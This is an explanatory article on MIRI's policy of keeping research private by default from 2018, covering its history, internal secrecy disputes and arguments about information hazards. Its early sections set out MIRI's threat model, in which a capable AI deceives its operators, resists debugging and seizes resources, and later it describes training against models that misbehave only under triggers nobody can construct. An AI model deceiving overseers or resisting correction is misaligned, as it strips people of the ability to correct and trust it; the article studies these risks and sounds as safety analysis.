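# MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default, 2018 onward

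## What was MIRI, and how did it do research before 2018?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of very capable AI systems. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". In December 2020 it said that the main research it had pursued under this policy had "largely failed". Because MIRI had kept most of that research private, donors and other scientists had little evidence for judging the work or the decision to withhold it.

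### The organisation and its leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the question of how to make such systems safe. For some years it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main activity.

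Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, became executive director in June 2015. In a post inviting questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, he described MIRI's subject as the technical problems of long-term AI safety. Yudkowsky worked under him as a senior research fellow but had more influence than that title suggests. When MIRI rearranged its leadership in 2023, it made Yudkowsky chair of the board and explained that his views already carried a lot of weight in its strategy. Soares became president, and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. Soares was still president in October 2026, when Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone.

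### Why MIRI expected AGI to be dangerous

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do many kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers call the things an AI system can do its "capabilities", and a "capabilities insight" is an idea that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its discoverer wanted it for. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend; *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a similar formulation. MIRI's researchers often meant something stricter. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) reserves "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues *beneficial* goals, which excludes a system that faithfully serves a malicious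 user.

The first premise in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) is that humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals. Soares and Fallenstein argued that this ability, rather than strength or speed, gave humans their dominance over other species, and that a machine with more of it could develop its own means of controlling its surroundings. They reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a highly capable system would have an incentive to take the resources within reach, many of which humans are already using. It would also have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist being debugged, since a changed system might no longer pursue the original goal. This could happen without malice or a lust for power if a capable system's goal left out something people care about, and Soares and Fallenstein thought most possible goals would.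 They therefore expected this outcome "by default", meaning unless designers did something specific to prevent it.

In a post on MIRI's plans, Nate Soares (2018) used an analogy to evolution to explain why developers could not simply give the system the right goal. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but it produced humans who want things that merely used to go along with doing so. For example, people eat ice cream and use birth control. Training that selects a machine for success at one task might likewise produce one whose internal goal is something else. The human case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it gives little idea of how often training would produce one. Soares wrote that he could not say much about large parts of the question without talking nonsense.

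### Gradient descent

The training process he had in mind was gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A network is in essence a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, or parameters. As the introductory essay *AI risk intro 1* has it, developers can begin by setting the parameters at random, let the system try the task and fail, and then use gradient descent to find which way to shift every parameter so that it fails slightly less. For a single parameter *w* the rule is:

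new *w* = old *w* − η × (d*L*/d*w*)

Here *L* is the error, d*L*/d*w* is the slope (how fast the error grows as *w* grows), and η is a small step size that the developer picks.

Suppose the whole formula is "multiply the input by *w*", and the only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. Start with *w* = 1. The output is 2, which misses by 4. If *L* is the square of the miss, then *L* = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will lower the error. With η = 0.05, the new value of *w* is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6, and the error has fallen to 5.76. Further steps move *w* towards 3, where the error is zero.

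Anyone can look at this finished "network" and see that it multiplies by three. A modern network can have billions of parameters, and gradient descent adjusts all of them together over an enormous number of examples. Each parameter has its value because that value, in combination with all the others, lowered the error, and no engineer decided what it should do. An engineer can read every number in the network and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. In *The Problem*, a later statement of its case, MIRI wrote that developers "grow" such systems rather than design them.

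The worry about goals is harder to settle because networks are hard to read. Gradient descent adjusts a network based on its performance on the training examples, but two networks that perform equally well on those examples can behave quite differently elsewhere. If developers cannot read the parameters, they have no direct way to tell which of the two they have made. In 2018, Soares feared that the field could "hill-climb" to AGI this way, through small blind improvements, without anyone understanding what they had built.

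### Deconfusion

MIRI responded by working on the understanding first, and its staff came to call this work "deconfusion". Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in the nineteenth century.

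Those concepts resolve the puzzle by defining two collections as "the same size" if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight items to the front of an endless list moves every old item down eight places, but the new list still pairs off with the old one, so its size has not changed. The child's mistake is in the subtraction. Taking the even numbers away from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, but taking away every whole number above 8 leaves only a handful. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, and the step from the first equation to 8 = 0 is invalid. Soares's point was that he could see this because somebody else had cleared up the confusion and anyone who studied the subject could then learn the solution, not because he had become cleverer than the mathematicians of 1700.

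Soares thought that alignment was still at the stage of the ten-year-old's questions. For instance, a Go program seems safe in part because it reasons only about a Go board, and some of the danger seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world. But he could not state precisely what separates these two kinds of reasoning. A hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits was still reasoning about the real world, while a chess program is not.

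### The 2014 agenda and logical induction

MIRI's main programme of this kind was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world would think and decide. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the agenda that December, along with six supporting papers. Soares and Fallenstein explained the approach through chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. The agenda therefore covered how a reasoner should model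 a world that contains it, choose between actions, handle mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It also covered designs that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and ways for a system to learn what to value.

The question about mathematical facts led to the programme's best-known result. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin nobody has looked at, but badly for the 87,653rd digit of π. That digit follows from arithmetic, and the theory requires anyone who is certain of a statement to be equally certain of everything that follows from it. Taken literally, the theory implies that a perfect reasoner already knows the digit. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need a sensible way to be unsure of it.

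*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no trader who uses a reasonably fast computer program and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for digits too far along to calculate. A trader could keep selling these shares, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average of 40 cents a share indefinitely. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must eventually price the shares near 10 cents, which is sensible when no quick method can predict the digits.

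Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure meets the criterion, and that the criterion implies many other desirable properties. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the procedure wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Publication before 2017

The logical induction paper was public, in keeping with MIRI's usual practice at the time. The institute released papers and ran workshops for outside researchers, and each year it forecast its progress in each research area and then graded itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. (It gave the area that included logical induction a 5 for both 2015 and 2016.)

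Even when MIRI published its mathematics, it did not assume the work was harmless. In a passage Soares quoted in 2018, MIRI board member Anna Salamon recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. She found this striking because the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. By her account, MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier idea about how a rational agent should choose. She did not say who did the check or what would have counted as failing it. Her account dates this screening to at least two years before MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default.

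### The strategic shift of 2017

In August 2016, MIRI announced that it would split its time between agent foundations and a second agenda, led by the researcher Jessica Taylor, that focused on machine learning (MIRI 2016). The researchers on the second agenda moved on to other projects during 2017, and MIRI said it had found the work less obviously tractable than its other research.

Meanwhile the senior staff had modestly shortened their timelines, their estimates of how long it would be before someone built AGI. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave several reasons. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI now named AGI as their goal. Another reason was the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Within a few months, programs had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest, and MIRI's staff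 attributed this to fairly general methods and a lot of computing power rather than any great conceptual advance. They concluded that AI might need fewer new ideas than they had thought to reach human-level performance in other areas. MIRI's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But they now thought earlier dates were more likely than before, and also that AGI was more likely to be built from something like the machine learning of the day.

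MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent just under $2.1 million, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). Cryptocurrency accounted for about 42% of the donations, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave $1.25 million, up from $500,000 the year before. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) said it planned to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and to let its budget grow to about $3.5 million by 2019.

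The engineers were to work on new lines of research that relied much more on writing and testing software. MIRI continued its older work on agent foundations alongside them. Scott Garrabrant reorganised that mathematical agenda into four problems, and he and his colleague Abram Demski wrote a public introduction to them. From the start, MIRI planned to keep the new lines private until at least late 2017, partly because it was unsure whether they might also help someone build AGI sooner. It planned to reconsider that autumn. MIRI had done some private research before, but never as so large a part of its work, and Soares forecast fewer new public results than in the previous two years. By the time MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) came out, the annual forecasts left out research that the institute did not expect to publish soon.

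## What did the nondisclosure policy say, and how was it applied?

### The wording of the rule

MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018, in the post where Nate Soares explained deconfusion. From then on, most of its researchers' results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. That decision would usually depend on "a specific anticipated safety upside", meaning that someone could say in advance how releasing that result would make AI safer.

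The policy mainly changed the default. Before 2018, MIRI screened some of its work, including logical induction, but its researchers generally published a result unless they saw a reason not to. Under the new policy, they kept a result private unless they saw a reason to release it. For example, a minor theorem that nobody could think of a way to misuse, or a particular way to benefit from, would probably have become a paper or a blog post under the old practice, but stayed private under the new one. An obviously dangerous result would have stayed private either way. The policy therefore mattered most for work whose consequences nobody could foresee, and Soares thought that much of MIRI's research was like this.

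The rule left several details unspecified. It covered "most" results, but Soares did not list the exceptions. A safety benefit was only "usually" the ground for release, and he did not name any other grounds. He also did not explain who would decide or whether a researcher could appeal. The rule set no date for reviewing old results, although Soares expected that some delays might be very long, because it can take years to see where an idea leads. He accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach other people to affect how anyone builds AI.

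When MIRI released a result, Soares wanted to be able to choose its audience, which might be the general public, another safety group that worked in private, or a group he trusted to be careful with it. He was also willing to share unfinished ideas with an AI project that was committed to the common good, took security seriously and was very interested in this kind of research. He gave no example of MIRI having done this.

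### Publication, contracts and classified work

MIRI's staff could still publish, even results they found while working mostly on private research. In the announcement, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on one such result, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the 2014 agenda's question about trusting a successor. He said a paper on it would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

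The policy was also not a nondisclosure agreement, meaning a legal contract to keep something secret. Soares presented it as a decision about how MIRI would handle its own results, and he did not mention asking anyone to sign anything. Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine learning agenda, strongly criticized MIRI's secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI.) She wrote that nobody had pressured her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but her evidence covers only the years up to 2017.

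The rules for classified government work are even stricter. A government grants clearances after background checks, limits each secret to people who need it for their job, and can prosecute someone who reveals it. As a private employer, MIRI could not prosecute anyone, so it depended much more on its researchers agreeing that secrecy was worthwhile.

The strictest arrangement Soares described was MIRI's use of "closed" research rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that the ideas discussed would not leave. An idea could be released only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", and only if everyone actively supported releasing it. MIRI introduced the closed rooms and retreats partly because researchers reported thinking more freely in them.

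### The research that stayed public

By 2018, MIRI mostly described its work on agent foundations as the study of "embedded agency". Soares wrote that this remained a major focus and referred readers to Garrabrant and Demski's public introduction, but he did not promise that MIRI would publish every new result on the subject.

MIRI made its clearest exception to the policy for Evan Hubinger, who joined the staff after an internship at OpenAI with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Hubinger wrote that his research would "remain public by default". He and MIRI had discussed the nondisclosure policy and agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. Because the exception covered the whole agenda, he did not have to argue for releasing each paper.

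Hubinger worked on "inner alignment", the problem of mismatched goals that Soares had illustrated with evolution and ice cream. He wanted to solve it for amplification, a proposal of Christiano's. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing them to copies of an AI model. Developers then train the model to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together, and repeat the process with the improved model. If the model picks up the wrong goal in one round, later rounds build on an untrustworthy system.

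Hubinger's approach to this was "relaxed adversarial training". In ordinary adversarial training, one program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave properly on them. This fails if the model would misbehave only in a situation that the program cannot construct. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the solution to a calculation that no present computer can finish. The relaxed version lets the program describe such a situation without producing it, so developers can penalise the model if it would misbehave there. To do this, they need a way to judge what the model would do in a situation they can only describe.

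Hubinger wanted to publish because he thought that making AGI safe would take the work of an entire field, and he planned to keep collaborating with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. He would still check his results for possible harms before publishing, but would try to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk. This reversed MIRI's 2018 default, under which a result that looked harmless but had no particular use would normally stay private.

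Soares thought that Hubinger had made the policy sound more restrictive than it was. In a comment under Hubinger's post, he wrote that if everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, then it should be, and that this "doesn't require a bunch of bureaucracy". He added that the policy existed "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". (Soares later referred to this comment as his own, in a reply to Taylor in 2021.)

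This rule is weaker than the one in the announcement. In 2018 a release usually needed a specific benefit to safety, but in the comment it was enough for the researchers to agree that their work should obviously be public. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the announcement allowed exceptions. But a researcher who had read only the announcement could reasonably have thought that public work needed MIRI's permission, and Hubinger did discuss it with MIRI before he joined.

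Even the weaker rule favoured secrecy when a team disagreed. If three of its four members thought their work was harmless and the fourth was uneasy, the work stayed private by default. Soares predicted that researchers with this kind of unease would find the policy very useful. He also worried about researchers who should have been uneasy but weren't. Machine learning researchers rarely withheld results because of their risks and had many social incentives to publish, so he expected many of them to decide without enough evidence that their work was obviously safe. He wanted MIRI to be a place where people felt good about deciding not to publish. But he wrote that the policy was not meant to override researchers' considered conclusions. He did not explain what MIRI would do if a whole team reached a considered conclusion that he thought was wrong.

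### Secrecy between colleagues

The announcement covered what MIRI shared with outsiders and gave no rules for what researchers could tell each other. Most of the public evidence about internal sharing comes from Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017, leaving about seventeen months before the announcement. Her posts therefore describe an earlier stage of MIRI's secrecy and cannot show how MIRI applied the policy after 2018.

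In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She recalled that MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on. Instead, they were to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. The stated reason was that a researcher who was asked might have to reveal that they had a secret project. If most people described their work when asked, refusing to answer would suggest that the work was secret.

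Taylor posted a second account, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), that December. In it she named Soares as the executive and wrote that researchers "were told not to talk to each other about research". This is a much broader restriction, since two people can discuss a theorem without asking about each other's secret projects. The narrower version fits better with the rest of what she wrote, because putting people with similar projects in touch would have had little point if they could not discuss them.

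Taylor also described pressure over things other than ordinary research results. People at MIRI discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when someone would develop AGI. They argued that if "rationalists" (the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, which included many MIRI staff) seriously discussed the subject, AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous. Taylor expected AGI later than MIRI's leaders did. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. MIRI had published a summary of its own staff's timelines in 2017, so it did not object to every public statement on the subject. It may have worried more about a detailed discussion than a summary, but Taylor did not report anyone drawing that distinction.

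According to *Occupational Infohazards*, some of MIRI's mathematics was also secret, including work on extortion and "precommitment", which means binding oneself in advance to a course of action. Someone who has credibly committed never to pay a blackmailer may be a less attractive target. Taylor wrote that MIRI kept this work private because of harms that it mostly did not specify. More broadly, she complained that MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the dangers of publishing, but not to think as carefully about its benefits or the dangers of concealment. She also thought that researchers could not check whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was itself secret.

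### Soares's reply

Soares replied at length in the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, describing many of Taylor's claims as "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted" and warning that his own memory was fallible. He had been more conciliatory in the comments on her first post, writing that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

He objected that Taylor's account of the rule about colleagues made MIRI's policies sound much more top-down than they were. As he remembered it, the pressure for secrecy came from researchers who wanted to do some of their work in private. The staff then had long discussions about what people could keep private about a project. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and general direction private, but found it harder to decide whether the leader could also hide who was working on it.

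A project leader cannot decide alone whether to name the project's staff, because doing so can reveal who works on secret projects. Suppose MIRI has ten researchers, and six of them work on projects whose leaders are happy to name their staff. Anyone can then work out that the other four are probably doing something secret. To protect those four, the open projects would also have to keep their members' names private. This is how researchers who each wanted some privacy could end up with a rule that covered everybody, including people such as Taylor who had not wanted it.

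Soares recalled that the researchers kept returning to these questions when he wanted them to get back to work, and that he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". When Taylor asked him more questions, he tried to tell her that she should work on whatever she wanted, as privately as she liked, and that people on a private project would let her know, perhaps through him, if they needed her. He also remembered stressing that MIRI had changed only "the defaults", and that she was welcome to publicise her own research with his full support.

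Taylor replied that she remembered the rule being communicated from the top down at a meeting. She said she had thought it bad enough to complain about, and that MIRI might have changed it as a result. She accepted that not everyone remembered such a rule, but said Yudkowsky had recently talked to her about it and had not disputed that it was the policy at some point.

The two accounts agree that MIRI had private projects by the middle of 2017, that researchers did not have to reveal that they were on one, and that Soares acted as a go-between. They differ over whether Soares was giving an instruction or offering help. An employee could easily hear her manager's offer as an instruction, particularly at a meeting about secrecy, so both people may be telling the truth as they remember it. Both were describing conversations from more than four years earlier, and neither produced a written copy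 of the rule.

Secrecy could also make an ordinary conversation harder to interpret, as another disagreement between Taylor and Soares shows. Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, refused to explain further because it would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out for herself. She took him to be implying that he knew of a workable design. Soares remembered an argument in which she seemed confident that AGI was a long way off. He had answered in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing ideas were already in the published literature. He did not think this was especially likely and only meant to show that her confidence needed more support.

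Soares also used to recommend that researchers try every six months or so to write a rough program for a safe AGI, ignoring the limits of real computers. They would fail, but the place where they got stuck would show them what they were confused about. Soares guessed that he had mentioned this exercise to Taylor in shorthand and that she had taken it as a suggestion that she could design an AGI by herself. He denied having a design or ever thinking that she could produce one. Taylor added his corrections to her post, though she still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. In most workplaces, a manager who hints at a great discovery and refuses to describe it is probably exaggerating or joking, but Taylor had less reason to assume that at MIRI, where some people really were keeping ideas to themselves because they might be dangerous.

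This exchange also bears on when the policy began. Soares suggested that the misunderstanding might have come from, as one possible source, a conversation "shortly after MIRI switched to non-disclosure by default". Taylor left in June 2017, so Soares seems to have remembered the switch as at least seventeen months earlier than MIRI's announcement of it. In the announcement, however, he described the decision as recent. The most likely explanation is that MIRI first made secrecy the default for some projects when it began its new lines of research in 2017, and extended it to most of its work by 2018.

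If so, the purpose of the secrecy may also have changed. In 2018, Soares said one advantage of the policy was that researchers could tell each other about a new idea first and worry about its dangers later, before anyone released it more widely. Taylor described almost the opposite situation, in which researchers could not ask what their colleagues were doing. MIRI might have dropped that earlier rule after she complained, or kept it for a few projects while most of the staff talked freely. Neither her posts nor Soares's replies settle this.

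Taylor also wrote that MIRI's secrecy had harmed her mental health, because she could not talk freely about parts of her work that distressed her. Others disputed this explanation and pointed to causes outside MIRI. Soares wrote that he was sad about what she had gone through, but did not recognise the outlook she felt MIRI had forced on her.

### The comparison with classified work

Many readers of *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* were surprised that an organisation would keep secrets from its own researchers, and one commenter called it "nuts". MIRI's staff presumably understood why AGI was dangerous, so they were unlikely to misuse an idea. To solve alignment before less careful people built AGI, they needed to work as productively as possible, which meant talking to each other without asking permission.

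Another commenter replied that such secrecy was normal in government, especially in military work. People with security clearances often cannot discuss a project with teammates who do not need to know about it, and sometimes cannot admit that it exists. The commenter did not know how MIRI's rules worked in practice and took no position on whether its research needed protecting. The comparison shows that organisations can function with this kind of secrecy, but not that MIRI had a good reason for it.

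A third commenter explained why an employer might limit what even trustworthy staff know. People reveal secrets by accident as well as on purpose, and the risk grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance of letting something slip in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18% with 20 people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 4% with four.

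There was also an argument for setting up such rules early, since researchers may tell everyone in the office about a discovery before they realise it is dangerous. An organisation that expects to make such a discovery might therefore want to be in the habit of secrecy before it has anything worth hiding.

Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, including about which projects existed, but she objected to the ban on asking. She argued that the ban hid only which researchers currently had a secret project, and that nobody could learn much about building AI from that. A colleague trying to work out MIRI's ideas would learn more from reading published papers than from tracking who had become secretive and when. MIRI could have let researchers say that they were working on something secret without saying what it was. This would have protected the ideas just as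 well and let people ask each other about everything else.

One reply to Taylor was that some researchers might have preferred the stricter rule, because never discussing their work is easier than remembering exactly which facts are secret. That is a reason to let people stay silent if they want to, but Taylor answered that the rule she remembered was compulsory. A better reason for a ban is that MIRI was small and its researchers had well-known specialities. If an expert in a narrow branch of logic announces that they have joined a secret project, their colleagues can make a good guess about its subject. Even then, the people guessing would be other MIRI researchers, and they would learn the topic but not the results.

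On the available evidence, Taylor's alternative looks better than the rule she described. She also inferred that because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, it must have had another, such as controlling staff by isolating them from each other. Soares's account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that researchers with little experience of keeping secrets tried to agree on etiquette for it and their manager lost patience with the discussion.

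## Why did MIRI think publishing alignment research could be dangerous?

MIRI's main safety reason for the policy was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares gave this reason in the November 2018 announcement along with several others, mostly about how much better researchers work when they don't have to show anyone the results. He wrote that he was only describing how he saw the decision, and was not trying to persuade every rational reader to make the same one. He left some steps of the argument implicit, but in full it runs roughly as follows:

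1. If MIRI succeeds, it will understand how to build powerful AI systems that people can aim at a chosen goal. The same understanding might help people build powerful systems of any kind.
2. If AGI arrives sooner, researchers will have less time to learn how to make it safe.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will help capabilities.
4. MIRI can publish a private result later, but it cannot take back a published one.
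5. Early results are of little use to other people, so waiting costs little.

MIRI should therefore keep a result private until it has a good reason to release it.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to describe how MIRI's research might turn out. In the harmless case, it would resemble interval arithmetic, a way to keep track of rounding errors. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three decimal places stores one third as 0.333, and multiplying this by three gives 0.999 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound, so one third becomes "between 0.333 and 0.334", and three times that is "between 0.999 and 1.002". This shows the user how large the error could be, but the computer has to multiply twice, so nobody would use this method to make a program faster.

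An alignment result of this kind might let developers check which goal a system is pursuing without making the system better at pursuing it. Soares thought in this case MIRI should spread its research as widely as possible, especially once it was easy to explain, so that the people building powerful AI would adopt it.

In the worrying case, MIRI's research would resemble probability theory. Pascal and Fermat worked on its foundations in 1654 to answer a question about gambling. Nothing they wrote would let anyone classify a photograph of a cat, but modern image classifiers use probability heavily. A typical network gives each possible label a probability, and gradient descent reduces an error such as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the error is about 0.22 if the network gave "cat" a probability of 80%, and about 2.3 if it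 gave "cat" only 10%.

An engineer can copy this formula into a program without knowing where it came from, and Soares accepted that people can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. But he argued that probability theory and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and that researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms.

The analogies show that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely either is. MIRI's plans made the second outcome more plausible than it would be for most mathematical research. One aim of the private research was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would apply just as broadly and be easier to align. Other people might have tried to make this alternative faster or cheaper than existing methods, though MIRI was not trying to do so.

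The first analogy may also be too reassuring. Suppose a company holds back a powerful system because it cannot control the system. A method of controlling it would let the company sell it and spend the money on building a stronger one. The method would then have sped up AI development without making the first system more capable.

### Why earlier AGI would be worse

Soares wrote that humanity never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping everyone out. But he worried that AGI might arrive before anyone understood how to align it.

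He expected the research to be "serial", meaning that people could not clear up some confusions until they had cleared up others. If solving alignment takes six steps of three years each, and each step depends on the one before, the work takes 18 years no matter how many researchers join. An insight that removes one step saves three years, but if it also brings AGI forward by five years, the researchers are two years worse off.

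*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined a different danger, that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer. Bostrom thought greater openness might also speed up AI a little, but this concerned him less. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader cannot be far ahead. He gave the example of a system that needs another six months of safety work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could take that time and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to choose between safety and keeping its lead. He made the same point about a safety method that makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

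The two dangers depend in opposite ways on how far off advanced AI is. Bostrom thought that if it is a long way off, publishing research now may do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time the race reaches its final stage. Soares worried more about publishing when AGI is far off, because capabilities researchers then have longer to develop an idea. Both can be right, because an idea that everyone knows gives nobody a lead over their rivals but may still have brought AGI closer for all of them.

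Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques separately, calling it "unambiguously good" provided that it did not reveal too much about how to build advanced AI. Soares holds a similar view of research that resembles interval arithmetic. MIRI's argument for secrecy is that researchers often cannot tell whether their work meets Bostrom's condition.

### Can anyone tell which insights are dangerous?

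In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his categories, the "development hazard", covers progress in a field that leads to new and dangerous abilities. His main example was physics, which many people entered for the joy of discovery, and where early work on quantum and particle physics laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Bostrom thought these physicists could perhaps be excused for not considering such consequences at the time, but that later scientists have less of an excuse because they know what happened.

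The history of the atomic bomb supports MIRI's claim that theoretical work can have terrible uses that its discoverers did not intend. But it also suggests that such uses are somewhat predictable. Bostrom cited the physicist Leo Szilard as evidence that others could have seen the danger by 1933, twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. A scientist who waits may therefore get a warning between the first discovery and the weapon. Soares relied on a similar idea when he argued for long delays.

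However, MIRI cannot learn where an idea leads just by waiting. Somebody has to develop it, and if MIRI keeps it private, only MIRI's small staff can do so. An idea that nobody develops might be no easier to judge after ten years. Soares did not say what MIRI would have to learn during a delay before it could release a result.

A similar problem affects any attempt to decide whether research helps safety more than capabilities. Soares discussed this subject in another post, *A note about differential technological development* (2022). One commenter objected that most of the ways research might help alignment have not happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like and will usually decide that their own work is good. The commenter was criticising people who justify capabilities research as a help to safety, but a researcher might also find it flattering to believe that their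 unpublished theorem is too powerful to release.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom raised the related concern that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since the benefits of the information may be much greater than the harm. He catalogued possible harms but did not try to estimate how common they are.

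### Is it safer to wait?

The best reason for waiting is that it is much easier to reveal a secret than to make public information secret again. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects aimed at the long-term future, included this point in a summary of writing on information hazards. Bostrom made a similar point about AI in a note to his 2017 paper, observing that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

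But waiting also has an irreversible downside. If AGI arrives in 2040 and MIRI releases an important result in 2035 instead of 2025, other alignment researchers have five years to build on it instead of fifteen. Soares acknowledged this, and added that a longer delay makes it more likely that somebody else will waste time rediscovering the same result.

A commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, was planning a dissertation on AI systems that have a limited effect on the world. They worried that they might duplicate something MIRI already knew, which would be frustrating, but they understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial.

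Rediscovery also limits how much secrecy can achieve. If an AI company would find an idea a year after MIRI did, withholding it delays the company by at most a year. Nonlinear's summary recommends asking how "potent" a piece of information is (how large its effects could be) and how rare it is (how many people already have it or soon will). Hiding information that is potent but not rare achieves little, and it makes more sense to control how people use it.

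MIRI had some reason to think that its insights were rare, because few people worked on its questions. Publishing an idea could do more harm if no capabilities researcher would otherwise find it, but withholding it is also a greater loss to alignment research if no other alignment researcher would find it.

### Research of little present use

Soares also defended the policy by saying that MIRI's results were not very useful to other people. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he did not expect them to, because its purpose was deconfusion. He compared MIRI's current research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could only record it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same ideas in a few equations, and most scientists could reasonably ignore the notebooks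 and wait for those.

This seems to conflict with the claim that MIRI's research might be dangerous. If engineers have no use for a result, they cannot use it to build AGI.

Soares distinguished between the present and later usefulness of MIRI's research. Logical induction was no help in building an AI product in 2018, just as probability theory was no help in classifying photographs in 1654. But he thought that MIRI's ideas would become useful once its researchers had connected and simplified them, and that they might then be useful for both alignment and capabilities.

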